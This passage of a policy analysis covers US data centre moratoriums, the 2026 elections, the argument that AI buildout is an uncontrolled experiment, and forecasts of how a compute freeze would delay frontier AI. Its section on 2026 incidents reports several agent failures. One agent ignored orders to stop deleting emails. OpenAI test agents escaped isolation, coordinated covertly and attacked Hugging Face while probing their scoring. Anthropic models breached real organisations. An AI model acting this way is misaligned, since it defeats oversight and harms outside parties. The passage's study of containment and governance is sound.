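Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stronger moratorium. Two weeks later, the regulator resumed issuing permits after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres would affect communities. ERCOT had published no findings. ERCOT plans to report on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators will discuss the results on 17 December. By then developers will have had a month to obtain permits. Fox 7 Austin's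 *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

Abbott himself set the condition for ending the halt, and his office could decide it had been met before the public saw the review. Congress would have to vote openly to end the federal moratorium.

The table compares the main measures as of early December 2026.

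| Measure and status | Sites covered | Duration | What ends it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill, not passed | Sites used for AI at scale; dense or liquid-cooled sites above 20 MW | No limit | Laws on AI approval, workers and data centres, with a clause ending the halt | Slow AI and protect the public, workers and communities |
| New York order, in force | 50 MW or more | Expected to last up to one year | Completed environmental study | Bills, grid, water, air |
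| New York bill, awaiting the governor | 20 MW or more | One year | Expiry of the term | Bills, water, land, pollution |
| Texas grid pause, in force | New large data centres seeking a grid connection | No fixed date | ERCOT's audit and regulators' response | Grid, water, local effects |
| Texas permit pause, lifted | Data centres needing state environmental permits | About two months | Notice that ERCOT had gathered its information | Grid, water, local effects |

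### Halts that do not depend on AI safety

Developments in AI safety would not change when any of the state measures end. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, has no connection with the data centre order. Hochul's halt would last until officials finished the environmental study, even if every frontier developer broke the RAISE Act or Congress passed the strictest AI safety law in the world.

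The state measures also do little to separate AI from other computing. The New York bill covers data processing, web hosting and support for streaming services. This makes sense for a law about electricity and water, because the chips' use of both doesn't depend on the purpose of the computing. But it also means that a developer could train any model it liked once it had paid its full power costs, recycled its water and won local support.

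People who want to slow AI down may still welcome these measures. A developer that cannot build because of a water study goes without the new chips, just as it would if an AI safety law stopped construction. But a halt designed to protect the water supply gives officials no reason to wait for AI laws once the state has settled the local issues.

### The November 2026 elections

Voters strongly backed limits on data centres in the 3 November elections. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 local referendums in 12 states. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete, according to the Associated Press. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures, and the research firm Cleanview found that the side favouring limits had won at least 36 of them.

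Some of these votes targeted a single project. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67 per cent of voters backed a measure aimed at a 1.4 GW campus planned by Meta, and they also removed the mayor. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* reports that the local measures directly affect less than 2 GW among projects whose size is known. They may have a larger effect on officials elsewhere who now fear similar votes.

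The elections for governor affect much more capacity. Cleanview found that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 GW of planned data centres, or 41 per cent of the national total, including 88.4 GW in Texas. Data Center Watch, another research project, counted 12 winning candidates who support bans or moratoriums. Its count is probably higher because it included some who had expressed support without promising to act.

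Other figures in the news cover different sets of states. The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of planned capacity is in the five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts all states that will have Democratic governors, including many whose governors have not called for a pause. Cleanview's 41 per cent is the best guide to where a halt is likely, but it does not show how much construction a halt would stop, because many planned projects will never be built anyway. Rystad expects companies to complete only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030.

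Support for pauses crosses party lines in some states. Vivek Ramaswamy, Ohio's Republican candidate for governor, promised to halt approvals on his first day in office until the state passed his data centre law, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). He lost to Amy Acton, a Democrat who also backs a conditional moratorium. Candidates who supported moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama.

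About three-quarters of voters told the AP Voter Poll that they opposed a new data centre in their community. In a CBS News poll in the summer, opponents of a new local data centre outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. Neither result shows that most Americans want a national halt until AI is safe, because people may object to noise or higher bills near their homes but accept a data centre elsewhere. About a quarter of voters in the AP poll called AI data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, far fewer than said the same of the cost of living.

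### From January 2027

The next large halt is likely to be in Texas. Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* that she wants laws that give communities a say, protect household bills and end tax breaks for data centres. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need some of their votes. The legislature's session ends on 31 May, and it normally meets only every other year. If legislators have not agreed by then, Hinojosa will have to call a special session, lift the halt without new laws or leave it in place indefinitely.

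Estimates of what this would stop vary widely. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research thinks Hinojosa's win puts about 13 GW at risk in Texas. He expects projects with power connections, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. Rystad expects a pause lasting until new rules take effect in September 2027 to delay only about 3 GW, or as little as 1.5 GW if developers rush to get permits first. It estimates that pauses lasting another year would delay more than 10 GW. American data centre capacity would then be about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a reduction of 4 per cent.

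Rystad estimates that the pauses would have a small effect because most exempt approved projects. Only 16 per cent of the planned capacity that Rystad expects companies to build still needs approval. The federal bill would also stop projects under construction, which Cleanview puts at 56.7 GW, so its effect would be much larger than that forecast for the state pauses.

Other incoming governors have been less specific. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms told CBS News that she would immediately sign an order pausing new construction (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). Acton has not said whether she would act by executive order in Ohio, where Republicans control both legislative chambers. In New Mexico, Deb Haaland has promised an order on her first day that would last until the state adopts "robust protections". Cleanview found that OpenAI's entire planned pipeline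 is in states whose new governors backed a pause. Anthropic had already warned investors in a securities filing that moratoriums could delay or prevent the construction of facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*.

Writing permanent rules may take longer than imposing a pause. Illinois legislators have been negotiating a bill on data centres' energy and water use since the spring. Talks broke down again during their autumn session, and when reporters asked the bill's sponsor which issues remained, she said "everything", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Data center inaction* (2026). Negotiators hope to have a new text by 18 December. A governor who halts construction until legislators agree could face a similar wait.

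The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majority may not support a moratorium. Mark McCarthy of Georgetown University told The National that the new Congress was more likely to protect households from paying for data centres' power. Trump has called even Abbott's temporary pause "a mistake". Unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto, a federal moratorium would have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029.

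## The argument that the buildout is an uncontrolled experiment

On 2 December 2026, a month before his data centre bill was due to lapse, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He accepted that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Campaigners often shorten the argument behind his speech to the claim that AI companies are running an uncontrolled experiment on the public. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

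1. Larger training runs give models abilities and behaviour that nobody can predict.
2. Developers lack adequate means to contain or correct these models.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.
4. Some of the possible harms could never be undone.
5. Companies should therefore stop expanding AI data centres until protections exist.

Several well-known critics of the industry defend this argument's premises. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading textbook on AI, said in February that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, warns that developers are on track to build superintelligence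 with "no robust means to steer and control" it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* focuses on consent, accusing the companies of deploying dangerous technology without asking the public.

Fewer people defend the conclusion. Russell wants governments to require safety measures, and MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Leahy and Alfour's organisation, ControlAI, campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, but they reject a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that a ban does not directly address the risks and still leaves companies able to build dangerous AI. Sanders is unusual in wanting to halt both data centre construction and advanced AI development.

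### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence for the argument is that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have done things nobody asked them to do. The early cases were small. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It continued after she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to shut it down. At about the same time, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

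The most serious case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

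On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April. One of the models put harmful software online, and the software ran on 15 systems.

Sanders also said in his speech that Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He called it the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a government. His description could cover anything from opening a page behind a login to altering patients' records, so it is hard to say how serious the breach was.

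He also cited the November failures in air travel, banking and email as possible early signs of "catastrophic breakdowns". The failures are poor evidence for that claim. The worst stopped American flights for nearly five hours on 13 November. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that investigators have focused on a contractor's installation of a router. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed expert's theory that AI was overwhelming older systems, but offered no technical evidence.

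The July cases are much stronger evidence because the developers confirmed them. The cases show AI agents breaking into outside organisations without being instructed to. They do not show agents causing deaths or resisting every attempt to stop them, the outcomes predicted in the gravest warnings.

### What makes an experiment controlled

Philosophers have compared new technologies to experiments on society since at least the 1980s. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, set out conditions for running such experiments responsibly. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, met this definition, but a bridge of a familiar design does not. By the same definition,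 a new frontier model is closer to experimental than a data centre, which is mostly familiar technology.

Van de Poel starts from the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

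He derives 16 conditions from the rules for medical research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors. He asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and for ways for the people affected to influence the experiment or withdraw from it. He does not require informed consent from every person affected, because that would give each of them a veto however large the benefits to everyone else. It may also be impossible to inform people properly when nobody knows the risks.

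The table applies eight of his conditions to data centres and, separately, to the models that companies develop in them.

| Condition | The data centre | The frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Containment of risks | Largely met: officials can measure and limit noise, water use and pollution | Not met: agents escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems |
| Monitoring | Partly met: construction is visible, but outsiders often cannot tell who uses the chips | Partly met: some laws require incident reports, but developers can overlook incidents |
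| Ability and willingness to stop | Largely met: New York and Texas have paused permits | Partly met: companies can stop, but no American law says when they must |
| Gradual scaling | Not met: the record computing capacity of a single site more than triples each year | Not met: the compute for frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year |
| Avoiding lock-in | Not met: the four biggest builders will spend over $700 billion this year | Partly met: a company can withdraw a model unless others have downloaded it |
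| Democratic approval | Partly met: public bodies decide on permits | Hardly met: an American developer needs no public approval to train a model |
| Freedom to withdraw | Partly met: residents can move away, at a cost | Not met: people can avoid using AI but cannot avoid its effects |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | Largely met: an owner can shut a site down | Uncertain: it depends on the harm |

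The buildout also meets his condition that people can reasonably expect some social benefit.

Data centres do better than models on most of these conditions, but they do badly on gradual scaling and lock-in, the conditions that bear most directly on construction. Van de Poel's framework therefore best supports criticism of the buildout's speed and of how hard it would be to reverse. It favours expansion in small, monitored steps, so it does not imply that all building must stop. A government could follow it by approving a limited amount of new capacity each year and reviewing the past year's incidents before approving more.

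Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a technology is an experiment. He argues that in a scientific experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets the conditions and decides when to stop. Nobody has that position when a technology depends on laws, operators and users as well as machines. This applies well to AI, since the companies, their investors, customers and regulators all have a stake in what happens. Kroes gives a good reason to be careful with the word "experiment", but if he is right, there is also cause for concern, because nobody is in a good position to stop the system.

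### Whether developers can predict and contain their models

Developers can predict that more compute will generally make models more capable, but they are much worse at predicting how a particular model will behave once it has tools and freedom to act. OpenAI designed its July test for agents that could not communicate, but hundreds of them cooperated in an attack.

The first premise overstates how much the size of training runs matters, since a smaller run can produce a more capable model, as GPT-5's did. The number of agents and the design of the test also mattered in July, and Anthropic blamed errors in how it had set up its tests. It would be more accurate to say that developers cannot reliably predict what new frontier models will do. That claim is well supported, but it applies equally to models trained in existing data centres.

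The incidents and the developers' statements about alignment and monitoring also support the claim that containment is inadequate. The incidents happened during tests, which should be among the easiest situations to control because the developer chooses what the agents can reach.

A defender of the companies can reply that these were ordinary security failures, the kind engineers learn from. Anthropic can correct a badly configured test, and OpenAI can build stronger barriers between its agents. Both companies also stopped the agents involved. This reply somewhat weakens the claim that containment is impossible, but the companies were slow to correct the failures, and a more capable agent could do far more damage during such a delay. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and the earliest of Anthropic's tests may have taken place more than three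 months before the company disclosed them.

### Whether the public has agreed

American voters have had no direct say on whether companies should train frontier models. But people rarely give individual consent to new technologies, and van de Poel's standard requires only approval by legitimate public bodies. Supporters of the buildout can point out that voters elected a president who openly favours rapid AI development, and that state and local authorities have granted permits for the data centres.

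Data centre permits are weak evidence of consent to the risks from AI, because they deal with local matters such as power and water. Elections are also weak evidence, because each covers many issues at once. The 2026 elections also produced a Congress that may favour stricter rules.

Opinion polls suggest that many people would refuse if asked. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a poll released in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe, and only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo (Fortune, 2025). An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, and neither question was about data centres.

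Even if Congress clearly voted for the buildout, most of the people exposed to its risks would have no say. If an American company's agent did enter Australia's healthcare system, the patients there had no vote on any American law or permit. National approval can make the experiment legitimate at most for that country's own citizens, so this point supports international rules more directly than it supports a halt in the United States.

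### Which harms would be permanent

Companies can reverse much of the damage from incidents like those of July by repairing systems, changing passwords and restoring files, although they cannot make a stolen document secret again.

Publishing a model for anyone to download is harder to undo. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), on 1 December Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, a large Amazon model that users can download, modify and run on their own hardware. If researchers found a dangerous ability in Ergo next year, Amazon could stop distributing it but could not recall the copies. Any resulting harm would come from the decision to release the model, which a company could make without building another data centre.

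Human extinction would be permanent, but experts disagree about how likely it is. MIRI regards loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries more about the people who control AI. The July incidents show poor control over today's agents, but they cannot settle a dispute about systems that do not yet exist.

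### From dangerous models to fewer buildings

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject a construction freeze. Critics of the argument say the experiment begins only when somebody trains or runs a model in the data centre. A government could therefore allow construction while restricting what companies train.

Supporters of a freeze can answer with Collingridge's dilemma. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a site is under heavy pressure to use it, and its lenders, suppliers and employees have reasons to oppose limits on training. Stopping a site may be easier before these interests exist. This is the best reason for acting at the construction stage, but it depends on a political forecast. If legislators can pass strict limits on training despite this opposition, they do not need to freeze construction first.

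Another difficulty is that the incidents all occurred on computing capacity that already existed. A freeze that began the day before the Hugging Face attack would have prevented none of them, and OpenAI could still have repeated the test the next day. Supporters of a freeze can reply that further growth would make such failures larger. If OpenAI's compute grew to two and a half times its current size in a year and each agent needed as much as before, a similar test could run 3,000 agents instead of 1,200. A freeze would limit that growth, but anyone alarmed by what 1,200 agents did has a stronger reason to restrict how companies use the chips they already have than to stop them from adding more.

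Some researchers also think that halting progress would hinder safety work. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists this among the objections to slowing AI that she has heard. On this view, people can best study dangerous AI when they have something close to it, so developers should get as near to it as they can, then stop and do the safety work.

This objection is weaker against a construction freeze than against a halt to training, because safety researchers would still have today's models and the chips to run them. It also assumes that developers will recognise when they are close to danger and be able to stop. The events of July make both assumptions look doubtful. The objection still has some weight, because a freeze would make safety researchers compete with every other user for a limited supply of chips.

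Finally, critics dispute whether the fears of industry insiders count as evidence. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere. But he argues that many of them belong to the same close-knit movement, the Rationalists, and have talked one another into extreme beliefs. Their warnings also serve as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful.

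Karpf is right that the number of worried insiders proves little if they all learned their views from one another. His criticism works best against forecasts, such as estimates of the chance of extinction, and has little bearing on reports of what models have already done. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what the developers of the models behind it believe about superintelligence, and an outside organisation investigated it. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) responds similarly to left-wing critics who dismiss the warnings as hype that benefits the industry, arguing that exaggeration and real danger can exist together.

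Karpf wants to slow the buildout through fights over data centres. He thinks the Trump administration will never regulate AI sensibly and that rebuilding the government's ability to do so will take a long time. His case depends on a later government using the extra time well, but not on the premise about extinction or on trust in the industry's predictions.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

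When nobody can show whether frontier AI is safe, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Sanders puts it on the companies. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he compared them to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant whose food makes customers sick. He said the authorities would step in in those cases, yet Congress lets companies develop AI without basic safeguards. But in both examples the harm has already happened. In calling for a moratorium, Sanders is asking the state to act before a catastrophe, which requires a stronger argument.

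Others describe what companies should have to prove. MIRI wants a halt to last until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and expects this could take decades. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a British peer, supports a coalition that wants scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone resumes work on superintelligence. The Decoder reported that Russell prefers to call the coalition's demand a "proposal to require adequate safety measures".

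OpenAI's leaders now accept part of this argument. On 30 November Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that progress beyond certain levels of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They would place the burden of proof on the developer when a model becomes more capable, wherever it runs, rather than when a data centre is built. Stopping construction would be neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard.

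The usual argument for precaution is that officials can lift a halt that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This makes it reasonable to act on a fairly small probability of disaster, provided that the action reduces that probability. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if construction continues and 9 per cent if it stops for a year while safety research goes on. The question is then whether removing one percentage point of risk outweighs the harm done by the delay. If researchers learn nothing useful during the year, the chance stays at 10 per cent and the halt only postpones the danger.

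Van de Poel also warns about basing precaution on dramatic scenarios. In the early days of nanotechnology, people worried that tiny robots would copy themselves until they consumed the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who had described the scenario, later said it was unlikely and other problems deserved more attention. Experts take the possibility of extinction from AI more seriously than they took that scenario, but a law written only to prevent extinction could still miss more ordinary failures, such as a badly configured test.

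Grace answers the suggestion that restraint would be extreme by pointing out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human cloning, for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples also show that caution can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterial infection killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year. Her examples show that restraint is possible and fairly common, but each case still has to be judged on what the delay achieved.

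### The pause on recombinant DNA research

The best-known example came in 1974, soon after molecular biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Other genetic research and the construction of laboratories continued.

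The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work. They ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. Other risky experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

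Supporters of restraint can take encouragement from this pause. Scientists stopped promising work before anyone had come to harm, and they resumed it because they had agreed on how to contain the risk. They did not first have to prove that every experiment was safe.

The comparison lends much less support to a halt on data centre construction. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause only on the experiments that worried them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a pause on particular kinds of training or on certain tests of autonomous agents. Halting all new data centres is more like halting construction of every biology laboratory because a few might do dangerous work.

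Biologists in 1974 also had an easier task. The field was small, public money paid for most of the research, and few people stood to lose much money if it paused. Biologists already knew how to build secure laboratories, and weakened bacteria would not try to escape. AI developers have much more money at stake and do not yet have a containment method they can trust with their most capable agents. A pause on AI might therefore last much longer than seven months, unless officials ended it before anyone had found such a method.

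Asilomar also does little to solve the problem of consent, because scientists made most of the decisions. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say the following year, when Harvard planned a more secure laboratory for this research. The city council halted the riskier experiments in July 1976. A board of residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, which the city made law in February 1977. The Cambridge dispute resembles today's local fights over data centres, except that the Cambridge board examined the research itself, which the New York and Texas reviews do not.

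## How far a construction freeze would slow frontier AI

Supporters of a construction freeze want to give legislators and safety researchers time to catch up. Critics reply that the delay would be too short to justify the drawbacks of a freeze. Both arguments depend on how long a freeze would delay the most capable AI systems, and plausible estimates range from a few weeks to nine years. Much of that range comes from differences in when the freeze starts, how long it lasts and who has to obey it.

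### What the AI Futures Model predicts

The nine-year figure comes from the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines two of the milestones the model forecasts. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. An AI meets this standard if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

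In 2026 one of the model's developers used it to calculate what would happen if the compute for training and experiments stopped growing, using the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
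| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 would delay the automated coder by about nine years, but waiting until 2029 would cut that delay to one year. Including that year, the 2029 freeze would delay superintelligence by more than three and a half years.

### Why the effect starts near zero

A freeze slows AI in two ways. Companies can't keep making their training runs larger, and their researchers stop getting more compute for experiments, so they find better methods more slowly.

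The developer estimated the second effect from interviews and surveys of researchers. These suggested that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort (the useful research a company gets done). Experiment compute now roughly triples each year, which alone multiplies research effort by about 1.55 a year (2.5<sup>log₁₀ 3</sup>). The developer expected compute growth to slow to a doubling each year by 2030, which would lower the multiplier to about 1.3.

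Hiring adds less than compute, because the developer assumed that a hundred times more staff would give only about three times the research effort. If staff grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, hiring multiplies research effort by 1.1 to 1.2 a year. If compute multiplies research effort by 1.4 a year and hiring multiplies it by 1.15, compute supplies about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort: log 1.4 ÷ (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 0.7.

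When a freeze begins, researchers keep the chips they have, so research continues at the same speed. The loss grows as they go without chips that would otherwise have arrived. After a year, they have a third of the experiment compute they would have had without the freeze and, on these figures, do about 65 per cent as much research. After two years, they have a ninth of the compute and do about 42 per cent as much research.

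Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, so they need ever more effort to keep progress steady. If research effort grows at 30 per cent of its usual rate, progress in methods eventually slows to about 30 per cent of its usual rate too. The full slowdown takes years to arrive, and the developer estimated that progress would average about half its usual rate over the first 12 years.

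Growth in training runs supplies roughly half of overall progress in this calculation, and that growth has stopped. The other half continues at half its usual rate, so AI advances at about a quarter of its normal speed. The automated coder, which was a little over three years away at the start of 2027, now takes about twelve years from that date.

This simplified version ignores the growing use of AI in research. AI systems that write code add to a company's coding labour, which weakens the effect of a freeze. But they also need chips to test their ideas, and in the full model, extra coding labour can raise research effort by at most 15 times. The developer expected these effects to roughly cancel out.

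Compute matters more once AI systems do most of the research, because it then limits the number of researchers as well as experiments. Some forecasters estimate that five times more compute would make fully automated research about 3.3 times faster, compared with 1.9 times under the rule for today's research. This helps explain why even a late freeze greatly lengthens the time between an automated coder and superintelligence.

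### A second model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different measure, METR's "time horizon". An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

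Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and methods improve through experiments that need compute. Once the effects have settled, this gives:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experiment compute)

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute, which Whitfill and colleagues put at about 0.45, and r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of methods from 1 per cent more experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. When they let the number of research staff keep growing separately from compute, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent.

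By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would eventually reduce time-horizon growth by about 90 per cent. The AI Futures calculation implies a similar long-run reduction of about 85 per cent, since 30 per cent of the usual progress in methods is 15 per cent of the usual progress overall. Their agreement is only limited support for these figures, because both calculations assume that research needs ever more experiments. Progress would also take a long time to slow to these rates after a full freeze. Whitfill and colleagues expected their model to settle within months only because its inputs were growing so fast.

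The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single straight-line relationship between the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained about 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the gains tended to level off for the largest models.

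Whitfill and colleagues examined OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, but did not calculate the effect of a freeze. Compared with the earlier trend, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time by seven years. If a slowdown has effects this large, a lasting worldwide freeze could plausibly delay some milestones by many years. The main exception would be if AI systems improved AI so quickly that they no longer needed more chips, a possibility that the researchers' model rules out.

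### Who has to stop, and what they do with their chips

The nine-year estimate applies to a worldwide freeze that no developer can avoid. If only the United States stopped building, American companies could look for sites abroad and Chinese developers could continue to expand.

The calculation also holds training and experiment compute constant, but a construction freeze would stop growth only in total compute. A developer could still move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so ending inference entirely would roughly double its research compute. At the present growth rate, the same doubling would take about seven and a half months of construction. OpenAI would lose most of its revenue if it ended inference, but it could instead move a smaller share of its chips or rent chips from other companies.

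A developer could also give larger training runs priority over experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to it. That estimate dates from when OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute, and developers may have already moved some of those chips to training. Moving any that are left would delay the most direct effect of a freeze.

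Replacing chips in existing data centres could have a longer-lasting effect. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If operators could keep upgrading their chips fast enough to sustain that growth, their compute would still grow at about a third of its present rate on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would then eventually grow at about a third of their usual rate too. The bill published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office covers upgrades as well as new construction, so it would close most of this loophole if officials could detect the replacements.

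Pauses on permits take effect more slowly, because a company denied a permit today loses chips that would have started running one to three and a half years from now. In Rystad's longer scenario for the state pauses, American data centre capacity is 4 per cent lower at the end of 2029 than it would otherwise be. At the current pace of chip sales, the world's computing power grows by 4 per cent in a little over two weeks. If capacity were growing by only 40 per cent a year by then, the same growth would take about six weeks. The delay to AI progress would probably be shorter than these delays to capacity.

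### Why shorter forecasts mean shorter delays

The 2030 baseline is now out of date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project shortened its forecasts slightly again in a later update. These forecasts assume that companies advance as fast as the technology allows.

One of the project's methods, simple enough to check by hand, starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed must therefore rise from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that puts the automated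 coder in the spring of 2028.

The present speed-up, which is the forecast's starting point, is very uncertain. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but thought its method biased the result downwards. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of four times in an internal survey in April 2026. With the other settings unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.2 would put the automated coder about 33 months away, compared with 13 months for a speed-up of four. Another forecaster on the team gives a 60 per cent chance that the automated coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035.

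A closer milestone leaves less time for the freeze to take effect. If the automated coder is due in mid-2028, a freeze at the start of 2027 begins only a year and a half before it. Companies would already own most of the chips they needed, and many of the chips that the freeze stopped would have arrived too late to matter. This timing is much closer to the 2029 case in the table, where the milestone was 1.2 years away, than to the 2027 case, where it was more than three years away. Interpolating between the two results suggests a delay of roughly two years instead of nine, and moving chips into training would shorten the delay further.

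The people who expect dangerous AI soonest have the strongest reason to want a delay, but they should expect a construction freeze to delay it the least. If Trump's veto rules out a federal moratorium before January 2029, the automated coder that Kokotajlo forecasts for mid-2028 would arrive before the freeze, which could then slow only later progress.

A freeze can delay only what companies would otherwise have built, so it would also achieve less if construction is going to slow down anyway. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. It therefore expected a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035, five years later than the trend suggested. So far, however, companies have kept raising their spending quickly.

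### Could better methods replace new chips?

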